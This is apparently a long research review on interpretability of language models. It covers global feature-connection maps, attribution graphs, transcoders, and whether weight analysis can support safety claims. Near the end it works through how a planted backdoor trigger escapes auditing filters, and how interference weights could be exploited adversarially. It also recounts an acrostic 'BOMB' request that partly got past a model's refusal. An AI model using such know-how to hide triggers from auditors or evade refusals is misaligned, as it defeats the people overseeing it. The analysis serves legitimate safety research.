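In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared the strongest fixed links of the layer-20 feature in Gemma-2-2B that responds to "all" with its attribution graph for the prompt "The team completed all". The links to this feature from the layer-18 "all" feature and from a layer-16 feature appeared in both, as did the link from a first-layer feature to the layer-18 feature.

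But the strongest fixed links didn't include the layer-20 feature's largest input on this prompt. The embedding of "all" contributed 8.9 directly, slightly more than the layer-18 feature's 8.0. The layer-20 feature's de-embedding doesn't show this, because its top tokens are unrelated. Attention may have carried much of the embedding's contribution, and a de-embedding leaves out attention. Or "all" may have a fairly large direct weight that is still smaller than those of a few irrelevant tokens. The published comparison doesn't separate these explanations.

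The agreement on the other links is not very surprising. An exceptionally large virtual weight usually produces a large edge, unless the source feature is inactive or attention cancels the effect. The comparison therefore mainly tests whether the source is active, and a feature that responds to "all" will be active on a prompt ending in "all".

Golimblevskaia and colleagues say they can't guarantee that the same links will appear in every context containing "all". They don't report how many strong fixed links were missing from the graph, so the example can't show how reliable such links are.

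Dunefsky and colleagues found a broader match for links through an attention head. For the greater-than circuit, they ran GPT-2 small on 100 versions of the sentence about the war, varying the last two digits of the sentence's first year. They examined the layer-10 features whose activations varied most. On these prompts, the strongest inputs to those features through one layer-9 head came from first-layer features for two-digit numbers. The strongest fixed links through that head also came from features with two-digit numbers among their top de-embedding tokens. Only 100 of the vocabulary's more than 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. However, the researchers already knew from tracing a prompt which head to examine, and every prompt followed the same template.

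Fixed weights were a poorer guide to features that depend on context. Golimblevskaia and colleagues warn that strong links don't always hold across contexts, citing the strong link from an FAQ feature to the plant-insect feature. Several of the plant-insect feature's other strong links came from features that mixed related and unrelated tokens. Links into middle-layer features were especially noisy. The weights into one layer-12 feature, which responds to descriptions of a process or method, showed some meaningful structure, but the researchers had no principled way to separate it from the noise.

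Their examples don't follow the same link across several texts. They show only links that seem unrelated to what the target feature responds to. The FAQ feature might still help activate the insect feature in some unusual text.

### What the 0.72 correlation measures

Ameisen and colleagues tested how well attribution graphs, rather than fixed weights alone, predict the effects of removing features. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in the graph and measured how much the activations of later features changed, relative to their original values. They compared the sizes of these changes with the influence that the graph assigned to each pair of features. The average Spearman correlation, which equals 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, was 0.72.

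The result is good evidence that the graphs describe the prompts for which the researchers built them. It doesn't validate global weights, because the influence scores depend on each prompt. To calculate them, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If $M$ is the resulting matrix, the influence matrix is

$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots .$$

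The first term covers direct edges, the second covers paths with two edges, and so on. Every edge from a feature depends on the prompt, and the virtual weight is only one part of that edge.

In the example of Paris and French cooking, a graph for the travel guide and a graph for the recipe would each rank the two sources correctly, so the correlation would be perfect on both texts. The fixed weights would still give the wrong order for the recipe. A correlation of 0.72 for prompt-specific graphs therefore doesn't show how well fixed weights predict.

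A related test suggests that the weights alone would do worse. Ameisen and colleagues also measured how much removing a feature changed the model's output. The feature's total influence through all paths predicted this change better than its direct edge to the output did. Like a direct edge, a virtual weight leaves out indirect paths, but it also leaves out the activation and attention. The researchers did not test virtual weights separately, though.

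The 0.72 figure is also a limited test of the graphs. It uses absolute values, so it doesn't show whether the graphs predict the right sign for an effect. The researchers kept attention patterns fixed when they removed features, so the figure also leaves out effects that work by changing where the model attends.

### When different prompts use different features

An accurate graph for one prompt may not apply to another, because different features may be active. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a general feature for saying "during", one that was active on all twelve. Each feature they found fired on only some of the prompts, and features were less general in larger cross-layer transcoders.

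Finding what activates one "during" feature on one prompt can't explain why the model writes "during" on another prompt where that feature is off. The virtual weights into the feature are the same on both prompts, but on the second they don't lead to any activation. A complete list of the feature's global weights wouldn't explain it either, because the list would cover only some of the contexts in which the model writes the word.

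To explain the behaviour in general, the researcher would need to find all the "during" features and combine their links. Ameisen and colleagues group related features by hand when they analyse a single prompt. They note that this makes it hard to study how well a mechanism generalises, because different features in a group may be active on different prompts.

Twelve prompts for one word is a small test, and its criterion is strict because a feature active on eleven of the prompts would still fail. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines a more gradual measure. It takes two graphs about different entities, finds the features that appear in both with the same role, and calculates their share of the total influence. Two graphs with few features in common could still score high if those features carry most of the influence. A high score would show only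 that the features recur, though, and the edges between them might still differ.

### The missing measurement

No one appears to have published a direct measurement of the correlation between global weights and attribution graph edges. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* comes close, but it compares weights with their average effects across a dataset, not with edges on individual prompts.

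Existing tools make the experiment feasible. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source library that computes the full attribution graph for a prompt, and it supports Gemma-2-2B with public transcoders for that model. A researcher could build graphs for several hundred short texts and compare the graphs' edges with the virtual weights between the same features.

Some correlation is guaranteed, because the virtual weight is part of the edge. Three comparisons would help to separate what follows from the algebra from what is a real finding:

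- Divide each edge by the source's activation before comparing it with the weight. Any remaining disagreement comes from attention and normalisation.
- Compare the weight with the whole edge, using only active sources. This adds the effect of differences in activation.
- Include inactive sources, whose edges are zero. This tests whether the largest weights belong to connections that the prompt uses.

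If the correlation were high in the first comparison and low in the third, the weights would describe individual connections well but give little idea of which ones matter on a prompt. The researcher should also test rankings based on the source's activation alone, on shuffled weights and on TWERA values computed on separate text. If activation alone predicted the edges almost as well, the weights would add little.

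The graphs should be unpruned, because a common way of pruning them would remove many cases in which a large weight had little effect. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), for example, keeps only the features that explain 80% of the effect on the output, and then only the strongest edges among them. The comparison should also report how much of each target's input comes from other token positions, since no virtual weight covers that part.

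The graphs omit inactive features, so a separate test is needed to see how well the weights predict whether a feature fires. For a sample of target features, a researcher could multiply each virtual weight by its source's activation, add up the results and check how often the total correctly predicts whether the target fires. The test texts should include near misses, such as "He caught the ball" for the "caught" feature.

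To test whether edges carry over between prompts, a researcher could take a feature's ten strongest incoming edges on one prompt and count how many remain in the top ten on other prompts where the feature fires. They could then do the same count for the connections with the ten largest virtual weights into that feature. If the virtual weights predicted the edges on a new prompt better than the edges from the first prompt did, that would be good evidence for using a global map.

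Some of the texts should be unlike the transcoders' training data. Ameisen and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal of a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so they couldn't trace the source of the refusal. Errors have no fixed weights, so a map that predicted ordinary text well could still fail on a prompt like this.

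## What have global connection graphs revealed, and where have they failed?

The best global map so far covers the addition of two numbers between 0 and 99. This task has only 10,000 possible prompts. Ameisen and colleagues ran the model on all of them to choose the features for their map, so for this task they didn't have to guess how a feature would behave on untested inputs.

### A map of two-digit addition

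Ameisen and colleagues kept every transcoder feature in the 18-layer research model that was active on at least 10 of 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: 36+59=". The prompts start with "calc:" because the model adds much better with it. They then calculated the virtual weights between the 2,931 features they had kept. They also examined the weights around the features that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to solve 36+59.

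A grid with one square for each addition problem shows which problems activate a feature at the equals sign. A feature for totals near 92 appears as a diagonal band, because all the problems on a diagonal have the same total. A feature for problems where one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 appears as regularly spaced dots. On these prompts, the grid describes the feature completely.

Most of the features belong to one of three groups.

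| Group | What the features respond to | Examples for 36+59 |
|---|---|---|
| Add features | one of the two numbers, exactly or roughly | a number ending in 6; a number near 30 |
| Lookup-table features | a combination of facts about both numbers | one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 |
| Sum features | a property of the total | the total ends in 5; the total is about 92 |

The add features connect to the lookup-table features, which connect to the sum features. For example, the "6 + 9" feature excites features for totals ending in 5 and directly promotes output numbers that end in 5. In parallel, features for the approximate size of each number connect to features for the approximate size of the total. Both paths excite a feature for totals ending in 95, which helps produce the answer.

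An attribution graph for 36+59 shows this route too, but only for one pair of digits. In the global map, the features for numbers ending in 5 also receive input from "7 + 8" features and others like them. Those features are inactive on 36+59, so no graph of that prompt could include them.

The lookup-table features also provide the intermediate step that the algebra predicted for detecting a total. Almost no features represent the complete answer before the last layers. Earlier research on neurons described addition in language models as a "bag of heuristics". Ameisen and colleagues' map shows how such heuristics feed into one another.

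Ameisen and colleagues found most of the map's edges interpretable, but they don't report a count or a blind rating. They tested the mechanism by intervening on Haiku's features for 36+59. When they reversed the activations of the features for a number ending in 6, the path for the last digit weakened, the path for approximate size stayed mostly intact, and the model output 98, which ends in 8 as 9+9 does. By the same logic, reversing the features for 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91, so they warn against reading too much into the digits. These experiments support the part of the map that 36+59 uses but don't test the thousands of other connections.

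The map also depends on the choice of features. At about the same time, Kantamneni and Tegmark described numbers inside language models using periodic components, like clock hands turning at different speeds. Ameisen and colleagues think the two accounts largely agree, but they acknowledge that transcoder features may not be the simplest way to divide the computation.

### Why a small domain helps

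If the 2,931 features came from the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, which has 10 million features, restricting the analysis to them cut the number of pairs from about 50 trillion to about 4 million. If feature directions were random, a feature would have roughly 600 weights more than four standard deviations from zero among the 10 million features, but an average of 0.2 among the 2,931.

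Restricting the map to features that help with the same task works because these features are much more likely to have real connections to one another. Training also penalizes harmful overlap between them more, since many of them are active together. A random sample of 2,931 features would reduce the number of pairs just as much, but it would lose real connections at the same rate as accidental ones, leaving the map nearly empty.

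Like ERA and TWERA, this method uses activation data, but it filters individual features instead of pairs, so it preserves inhibition better. If a feature for large totals always switches off a feature for small totals, ERA and TWERA score their connection at zero, but the addition map keeps it because each feature is active on some addition prompts. The map also keeps any interference between addition features that never co-activate.

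The cut-off of 10 prompts excludes some features that might matter. Only six problems add up to 5, so a feature that fired on just those problems would be left out, as would one that fired only on 36+59.

A bigger limitation is that the map covers only what these features do in addition problems. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* points out that a component can have different functions on different kinds of input. A feature with a clear role in addition may have other connections that matter when the model processes a train timetable or a list of citations, and the map would omit them if the features at the other end aren't active on addition problems.

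### The greater-than circuit

GPT-2 small can continue "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. This task offers a different kind of check because Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already worked out much of the mechanism in 2023 from attention heads and neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues traced one prompt with transcoders and found the same route, through head 1 of layer 9 to the MLP in layer 10. The strongest fixed connections through that head led back to features for two-digit numbers.

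They then tested how few features were needed to replace the layer-10 MLP. They ranked the features by how much their activations varied across 100 versions of the prompt, switched off all but the top few, and measured the model's preference for later years over earlier ones. They repeated this with the MLP's original neurons. A handful of features recovered most of the model's performance, but it took many more neurons to match that.

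The advantage disappeared when Dunefsky and colleagues included the 24th feature, which made performance drop sharply. They suggest that the drop might occur because this feature raises the scores of all two-digit years by about the same amount. That can't be the whole explanation, because raising all the years' scores equally doesn't change their probabilities relative to one another. Even the full transcoder didn't match the original MLP.

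For the fixed weights, this is a modest success, because they confirmed a mechanism that other methods had already located.

The interpretability company Goodfire studied the same task in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. It trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features for GPT-2 small, then selected the features that most influenced the most likely outputs for one prompt, in which the war began in 1711. It then examined what those features promoted when the war began in other years.

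Some of the features fit the expected mechanism, but the overall picture was messier than the one from the 2023 study:

- One influential feature promotes large numbers, especially those above 60, almost regardless of the starting year. It promotes 62 even when the war began in 1790.
- Another affects the output only when the starting year is between 1706 and 1714, and a third only when it is 1711.
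- One of the more influential features promotes small numbers, which works against the correct answer.
- Another promotes even numbers after odd ones. In ordinary text, it responds most strongly just before the second half of a contrasting pair, such as "pros and cons".

Goodfire suggests that choosing features from a single prompt may partly explain why the graph was messy. A feature that responds only to 1711 may have counterparts for other years, but it looks like a special case because a graph of the 1711 prompt would never include them. Dunefsky and colleagues chose the features whose activations varied most across 100 prompts, which favours features that respond to many different years. The two studies also used different kinds of transcoder, so we can't tell from their results which difference mattered.

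A global map could help find the counterparts of the 1711 feature. But Goodfire calculated only the features' effects on output tokens, not the fixed weights between features. Its study therefore supports using CLTs on this task but doesn't test the connections that Dunefsky and colleagues found through head 1 of layer 9.

### Which harms count as harmful requests?

One success of global connection graphs concerns refusal, a behaviour with no neat numerical structure. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that respond to harmful requests in general and help trigger refusals. In a companion study, Ameisen's team looked up the global inputs to these features and found features for many specific categories of harm.

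The general features are active mainly in conversations between a user and the assistant, while the specific ones are active mainly in text like that used for pretraining. The researchers infer that fine-tuning, which later trained the model to behave as an assistant, combined existing concepts of harm into a new general category. Studying a single prompt would be unlikely to show this, because a typical harmful request involves only one or two kinds of harm.

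This list shows which features can contribute to a refusal, but not whether they will be active when needed. In one test, a user asked Haiku to combine the first letters of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block" and explain how to make one. The model wrote "BOMB" and began to comply before it refused. At the word "BOMB", features related to bombs and to how-to requests were active, but they mostly failed to activate the harmful-request features. Artificially activating a "make a bomb" feature on that word activated the harmful-request features and allowed the model to refuse immediately.

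The connection from the "make a bomb" feature to the "harmful request" feature was available, but the model hadn't activated the first feature. The researchers think attention failed to combine the information about bombs with the request for instructions. A map of residual-direct weights would look the same whether or not attention combined them.

The labels are also less certain than those in the addition map. Even for addition, Ameisen and colleagues made many mistakes when they labelled features from ordinary text. For example, they mistook a "6 + 9" feature for a "total ends in 5" feature because of the numbers that followed it in the texts. They corrected the mistake using the grid of all 10,000 problems. No such grid exists for harmful requests, and the researchers expect mislabelling to be much worse with dozens of slightly different refusal features.

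### Most connections remain hard to understand

These successes are exceptions. Ameisen and colleagues hoped that global weights would give them a "connectome" of the replacement model, like a map of the connections in a brain, but they report that they mostly found the global connections between features rather difficult to understand.

They give two likely reasons: interference, as in the game feature's list of connections, and attention, which the basic virtual weights leave out.

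The successful cases avoid much of this difficulty because none required interpreting an arbitrary feature's connections across all text. The addition map covers a small set of features at one token position, after attention has brought in information about the two numbers. In the greater-than task, researchers knew where to look. The harmful-request result concerns the inputs to a few features whose role was already fairly clear.

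Interference and attention probably aren't the whole explanation. The one-layer model in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* still needed tens of millions of connections after the researchers removed the least effective ones. Feature splitting adds to the problem. Better filtering would help with the game feature, but a reader would still have to combine the connections of just as many separate "during" features.

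### Has anyone mapped a whole model?

*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used transcoders for the MLPs of GPT-2 small and SAEs for its embeddings and attention outputs. It calls a circuit "global" if it runs from the input to the output, and "local" if it ends at a feature inside the model. It traced both kinds on particular inputs, so "global" here does not mean input-invariant.

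They noticed that the weights between features stay constant, and they expected this to help circuits generalise. They argued that if a source feature was the main cause of a target's activation on one input, the target should usually activate again when the source does, unless new inhibitory features intervene. This is too optimistic, because the target may also have relied on smaller contributions that are missing from the new input, or the source may be less active than before.

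One of their circuits shows how much a fairly simple connection can vary. A feature that is active inside square brackets gets most of its input from an earlier feature for the opening bracket. On average, about 84% of that contribution passes through a single attention head. The head attends strongly to the opening bracket at first and less as the text continues, so the contribution shrinks with distance. After a nested pair of brackets had closed, the opening-bracket input was more than three times the feature's activation, because a closing-bracket feature cancelled much of that input.

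Ge and colleagues' most telling result comes from two almost identical sentences. GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary", and it gives the same answer if the first two names are swapped. Earlier work had treated both versions as one task with one circuit of attention heads. Ge and colleagues found that both versions use the same heads but completely different features. The model uses a feature for a name that follows "and" when "Mary" is the second name, and a feature for the person or thing the text is mainly about when "Mary" comes first.

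The labels for these features are informal, and the comparison covers only one pair of sentences, but it shows that a circuit that looks general when described in terms of attention heads can look specific when described in terms of features. Ge and colleagues say that their analysis might not generalise beyond the inputs they studied, and leave more general circuits to future work.

Most researchers still build these graphs one input at a time. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (May 2026) builds a separate circuit for each prompt, starting from the 4,096 most influential features and pruning further. In October 2026, Ding and colleagues reconstructed a separate circuit for each image and kept only positive contributions, so their graphs can't show inhibition.

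*Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) comes closer to a reusable map. It uses a transcoder to connect SAE features on either side of a layer transition. It sensibly combines a static graph of the pathways that could carry information between the two sets of features with a dynamic graph of the pathways that are active in a particular sentence or paragraph. But the static graph relies on summary activation statistics, so, like ERA, it depends on the dataset. It also covers only a chosen subject area and one layer transition.

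No one appears to have published a readable map of all the feature connections in a language model with several layers. Anyone can compute the complete set of weights for a model with transcoders by multiplying the matrices, but nobody has turned those weights into an explanation of how the model works.

### Training features to have fewer connections

Instead of filtering a dense set of connections afterwards, researchers could train the features to be sparsely connected in the first place. Dunefsky made an early, informal attempt with a transcoder whose output fed into an SAE. The training loss included a penalty on the weights between them:

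$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{TC}}+\lambda_2\sum_{i,j}\lvert e_j\cdot d_i\rvert .$$

Here $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{TC}}$ is the usual transcoder loss, $d_i$ is the decoder vector of transcoder feature $i$, $e_j$ is the encoder vector of SAE feature $j$, and $\lambda_2$ sets the strength of the penalty. Dunefsky reported that many of the transcoder's features were polysemantic and that the connections looked bizarre. He stopped working on the idea, but thought that further changes might make it work. One weakness of the penalty is that it treats all weights of the same size alike, whether or not they ever affect the SAE's features.

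Drori's sparsely connected CLTs, from 2025, use a mask instead. Each virtual weight $V_{st}$ has a mask entry $M_{st}$ that is either 0 or 1, and a target feature receives only the connections that the mask leaves on. Leaving out biases and normalisation, its pre-activation is

$$\tilde u_t=\sum_s M_{st}\,V_{st}\,\tilde z_s ,$$

where $\tilde z_s$ is the source's activation in the masked model. Gradient descent can't adjust a value that jumps between 0 and 1, so Drori trained a continuous value for each connection and rounded it when running the model. The loss rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises connections that remain on.

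In principle, the mask handles inhibition better than co-activation statistics do. Training should remove connections between features that never affect each other, but keep negative weights that stop a feature from firing in the wrong place. Drori also added SAEs for the attention outputs, which bring in connections through the heads, but the attention patterns still come from the original model.

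The results on Pythia-70m were ambiguous. Reconstruction improved as the mask allowed more connections, but the error stayed high even when all of them were allowed, because errors in each layer carried over into the next. The masked model had even fewer working features than the unmasked one.

Several of the surviving features were easy to interpret, such as one for capitalised words after "of" and one for line breaks inside parentheses in code. Drori doubted that these features' connections offered much more insight than the largest virtual weights in ordinary dictionaries would, but didn't compare them. Drori expected obvious benefits only with fewer than about 20 connections per feature, and this run had about 100.

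Scaling up would also be difficult, because the mask needs an entry for every pair of features. Drori proposed using co-activation statistics to choose about 1,000 candidate connections for each feature, then training the mask only on those. This would save a great deal of memory, but it could discard strong inhibitory connections before the mask is trained.

Training the language model itself with sparse weights avoids some of these problems. *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* calls this a straightforward way to ensure that a model's interactions are sparse and free of interference weights. Gao and colleagues say the circuits they found in such models are "global rather than datapoint dependent". But they also say the method's cost makes it unlikely ever to be used directly to pretrain frontier models.

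Sparse weights also don't guarantee that a small circuit taken from a model is faithful to how the model works. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori examined a pruned circuit that chooses between "he" and "she" to match a name. In the original model, one attention head attends strongly from the end of the sentence to the name, but in the pruned circuit it attends equally to every token. The circuit still gets the right answer because, after pruning, the head can only carry information from names. The circuit is easy to understand but leaves out how the original model finds the name.

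Drori criticises the pruning method, not sparse training itself, and the criticism isn't based on a direct test of the sparsely connected CLTs. Drori also trained those CLTs on the original model's activations and added a loss term for faithfulness, which gives them some protection, but a learned mask still carries some of the same risk. Drori expects attribution graphs to be more faithful than the pruned circuits, since the usual way of pruning a graph doesn't directly optimise the model's predictions, but says someone should check this by looking for graphs that wrongly predict the model's behaviour on new prompts.

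## Could weight-based circuit analysis support a safety claim about all inputs?

Testing circuits on new prompts covers only the prompts that someone tries, but a developer might want to know that no input will make a model sabotage code or help someone build a weapon. Nobody can check this by running the model on every input, because there are too many. Even with a vocabulary of just 4,096 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ different texts of 25 tokens.

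Fixed weights seem to offer another way, which we can set out as an argument:

1. A model's weights determine what it does on every input.
2. The replacement model computes what the original model computes.
3. People can read the replacement model's features and the connections between them.
4. Researchers could therefore examine everything that leads to a harmful behaviour and show that no input triggers it.

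Few researchers would say outright that weight-based circuit analysis could support a safety claim about all inputs, but the hope behind the idea is old. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) describes long-term goals that could come within reach if researchers solved superposition, including a contribution to safety. It presents these goals as aspirations, not as something interpretability could already do.

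### What the weights leave open

The model's weights determine its output probabilities for every input, but a map of virtual weights leaves out which features are active, where the heads attend and what the normalisation divisor is. A claim about all inputs has to allow for every value that these could take.

Suppose a target feature $t$ makes the model write insecure code, and no source $s$ can ever have an activation above $Z_s$. Ignoring normalisation, the residual-direct input to $t$ can never exceed

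$$\sum_s \max(V_{st},0)\,Z_s .$$

If this sum plus the bias and the most that attention could add were less than the threshold of feature $t$, then $t$ could never fire in the replacement model. This guarantee wouldn't depend on which texts anyone had tested.

The sum of the sources' largest possible positive contributions can be far above the threshold. For example, if half of 10 million sources have positive weights averaging 0.01 and each reaches an activation of 10, the sum is 500,000, while the threshold might be 5. Real text never produces a sum close to that, because only about a hundred features are active at once, but the weights don't show which hundred can be active together. Even with a strict limit of 100 active features, sources with weights of 0.1 and activations of 10 could contribute a total of 100, which is still well above the threshold.

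Some narrower claims do hold for every input. For example, a source with a negative weight through an attention head can never excite its target through that head. But a claim like this is much weaker than "the model will never write insecure code".

### Is the replacement model close enough?

The published figures for Anthropic's CLTs are impressive for a research tool but poor as the basis for a guarantee. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has the 21.7% reconstruction error mentioned earlier. Ameisen and colleagues report a smaller error of about 11.5% for the 18-layer model, but the replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts.

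The errors also limit how far influence can be traced in the graphs. In one example graph from the 10-million-feature CLT, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced through features to the input tokens. The rest started in error terms, which have no inputs and so can't be traced further back. With per-layer transcoders, 37% could be traced to the input tokens for the same prompt.

The local replacement model, which adds these errors back, still responds differently from the original when researchers alter a feature. Ameisen and colleagues found that one layer after the change, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences compounded from layer to layer. The sizes of the effects diverged much faster than their directions, and larger dictionaries made this worse, so training a bigger CLT may not help.

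There is also the problem that a CLT can match the model for the wrong reasons, because its training rewards it for skipping intermediate steps. An invented example shows why this matters for untested inputs. Suppose the model uses two steps to detect that properties $p$ and $q$ are both present:

$$e=\mathrm{ReLU}(2p-1),\qquad y=\mathrm{ReLU}(e+q-1).$$

In the training data, $p$ and $q$ are always 0 or 1, so $y$ is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. A transcoder can reproduce this in one step with $\hat y=\mathrm{ReLU}(2p+2q-3)$, which gives the right answer for all four combinations. But if an unusual text produces $p=1.5$ and $q=0$, the model's own circuit gives $y=1$ while the transcoder gives $\hat y=0$. If $y$ controlled a dangerous behaviour, a researcher who relied on the transcoder's formula would wrongly conclude that this text was safe.

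The evidence that CLTs skip steps comes mainly from the Boolean toy model described earlier, in which the CLT reproduced every output without using any second-layer features. The same researchers also compared graphs for Gemma-2-2B. In graphs from a CLT, nearly all of the contribution to the top output came from features in the first two layers, while in graphs from per-layer transcoders it was spread fairly evenly over all layers. We would expect this difference if the CLT skips steps, but it isn't proof, because nobody knows the true circuits in Gemma.

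All of these figures come from ordinary text or something close to it. But a safety claim is mostly about the inputs where a transcoder is likely to do worst, such as the scrambled malware request that produced almost nothing but error terms.

### Can anyone read the map?

It is also doubtful that people can read the features and connections, since even a one-layer model seems to need tens of millions of connections. Showing that one feature for a harmful behaviour never fires would not be enough either. Claude 3.5 Haiku has many separate features for saying "during", and if it has just as many for writing insecure code, the safety claim has to cover all of them.

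Even a correct reading of each part might not reveal what the whole model does. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer (2026) considers trying to show that a model isn't deceptive by inspecting one neuron at a time. Every neuron would pass, because no single neuron can be deceptive. Winer argues that deception, like other kinds of thinking, would lie in how the parts interact. Likewise, a list of connections that each look harmless would not show that the model isn't deceptive.

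Some recent work is more optimistic and would avoid the replacement model. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition and can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons contribute to a language model's output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

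If these results hold up, they would help a lot. A neuron reads and writes with fixed vectors, just as a transcoder feature does, so neurons have virtual weights too. (In many recent models each neuron reads with two vectors, which gives two weights per pair.) Those weights belong to the model itself, so there would be no reconstruction error. But attention would still depend on the text, and interference would remain because neurons share the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap's result also concerns sampled cases, and a claim about all inputs would have to account for the exceptions.

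### A trigger that the data never contain

Even if the replacement model were perfect and every feature had a clear label, researchers would still have to filter out the interference weights, because nobody can read 50 trillion connections. The practical filters discard connections that have no effect on the available data. A dangerous connection can also have no effect on that data, so these filters can discard it.

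Suppose someone has planted a backdoor in a model, a hidden behaviour triggered by a secret phrase. One transcoder feature, $S$, responds to the phrase, and a later feature, $H$, makes the model write insecure code. The virtual weight from $S$ to $H$ is 3. When the phrase appears, $S$ has an activation of 4, so it adds $4 \times 3 = 12$ to $H$'s input. $H$ has a threshold of 5, so it fires.

An auditor who doesn't know the phrase runs the model on 150 million tokens of ordinary text, and the phrase never appears. The activation of $S$ is therefore zero on every token, and

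$$\mathrm{TWERA}_{SH}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[z_H z_S]}{\mathbb{E}[z_H]}\times 3 = 0\times 3 = 0 .$$

ERA, effectiveness and helpfulness are also zero. An accidental weight of 3 between two unrelated features would get the same scores, so any filter based on those scores would remove both weights.

Finding the phrase once would barely change the result. Suppose $H$ also has an activation of 2 on 15,000 tokens of ordinary insecure code. One appearance of the phrase, with activations of 4 and 12, raises TWERA from 0 to about 0.005. The increase is small because TWERA measures a source's average contribution to its target, and the backdoor accounts for almost none of the times when $H$ fires.

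More data would help with triggers that are merely rare, but perhaps not enough. A phrase that appears once in a billion tokens has an 86% chance of being absent from a sample of 150 million. If the deployed model processed a trillion tokens a day, the phrase would appear about 1,000 times daily. If an attacker chose the phrase as a password, ordinary text might never contain it.

If the auditor kept the top millionth of the 50 trillion weights, used or not, 50 million connections would remain. In the 1,000-feature study, a significant proportion of the positive weights in this range were unused, so the backdoor would be among many other large, unused connections.

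This example favors the method by assuming that the transcoder has a feature for the phrase. Transcoders learn their features from text, so one trained on text without the phrase would be unlikely to have a feature for it. The phrase's effect would then probably end up in the error term, which has no weights to examine. The trigger could also be a combination of ordinary words that attention brings together, which a map of residual-direct weights would leave out.

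The loss definition of a real weight works better in one respect. The backdoor connection lowers the loss on the poisoned examples that taught the model the behaviour, so someone with all the training data could in principle recognise the connection as real. An outside auditor with only clean text couldn't, because the result depends on the data used to measure the loss.

### Could an attacker exploit interference weights?

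Interference weights might matter even when nobody has planted anything in the model. Olah and colleagues describe them as essentially noise, but also as real connections in the model. They mention the hypothesis that these weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model go wrong.

Suppose 100 active features each contribute either $+0.1$ or $-0.1$ to a target through interference. If the signs are random, the total is usually between $-2$ and $+2$, well short of a threshold of 5. But an attacker who can choose the features could activate 60 with positive weights and none with negative weights, for a total of 6. A filter would have good reason to discard all of these weights, since none looks dangerous individually.

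Studies of small networks support the general idea. Elhage, Hume and colleagues found that toy networks became sharply more vulnerable to adversarial inputs as superposition appeared, and later researchers have argued that attacks exploit combinations of features that natural data never contain. It's less clear how freely an attacker could combine features in a language model, whose input must be a sequence of tokens. Researchers do not appear to have traced a real attack on a language model to particular virtual weights between features.

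Olah and colleagues suspect that alignment research can mostly ignore interference weights. This is reasonable, because if a model had learned to pursue a harmful goal, training would presumably have built circuits for it, and the weights in those circuits would be real. Interference is a bigger worry when someone is trying to break the model. But Olah and colleagues say they aren't fully convinced, and that whether interference can be ignored may be the "pivotal question" for global analysis.

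A claim about all inputs can't ignore interference weights, because "no input triggers this behaviour" covers hostile inputs too. Someone who has removed those weights could claim at most that no learned circuit produces the behaviour, which would still be valuable but is a different claim.

### What a proof takes

Formal proofs of this kind exist for very small models. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model had one attention head, a 32-dimensional residual stream, no MLP and about 8,000 parameters. The 151 models were right on 99.92% of inputs on average.

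The researchers worked out how the models do this from tables of fixed weights, similar to the virtual weights between tokens in the tiny transformer. The QK table shows that the head attends more to larger numbers, with attention multiplying by about 3.4 when a number is raised by 1. The OV table shows that the head copies whatever number it attends to. The weights that bypass attention and those that depend on position are small.

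They then used this explanation to prove that a model's accuracy is at least a certain value. The proofs that use more of the explanation need far less computation, but they guarantee a lower minimum accuracy.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every possible input | 99.92% | about 140 trillion |
| Treat the direct, QK and OV paths separately | 95.31% | about 34 million |
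| Also use more of the explanation of what each path does | 70.2% | about 2 million |

The guarantee weakens because a proof has to assume that the unexplained weights take the most damaging values, whereas a filter sets them to zero. Gross and colleagues found that these worst cases add up quickly across the parts of a model, even when the actual noise is small, and named this as a key obstacle to proofs for larger models. The result also depends heavily on how the proof handles the noise. Without one refinement, the 70.2% guarantee fell to 34.9%, and some cruder methods guaranteed practically nothing.

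This is a much stricter test of an explanation than checking whether it looks sensible or whether a pruned model still works, but it isn't strict enough to support a safety claim about all inputs. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a guarantee of 95.31% allows nearly 790,000 mistakes. Showing that a behaviour never happens would require a guarantee of 100%, or a proof that any exceptions are harmless.

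A proof also needs a formal definition of the behaviour. "Outputs the largest number" is easy to define, but nobody has a precise definition of "deceives the user" that a program could check.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists two later papers that use compact proofs. It describes the method as a way to judge any causal explanation of a model, since a more accurate explanation should give a tighter guarantee. No one appears to have applied the method to a transcoder's connections in a language model. The proof would have to cover the transcoder's own errors and all the weights that the map leaves out.

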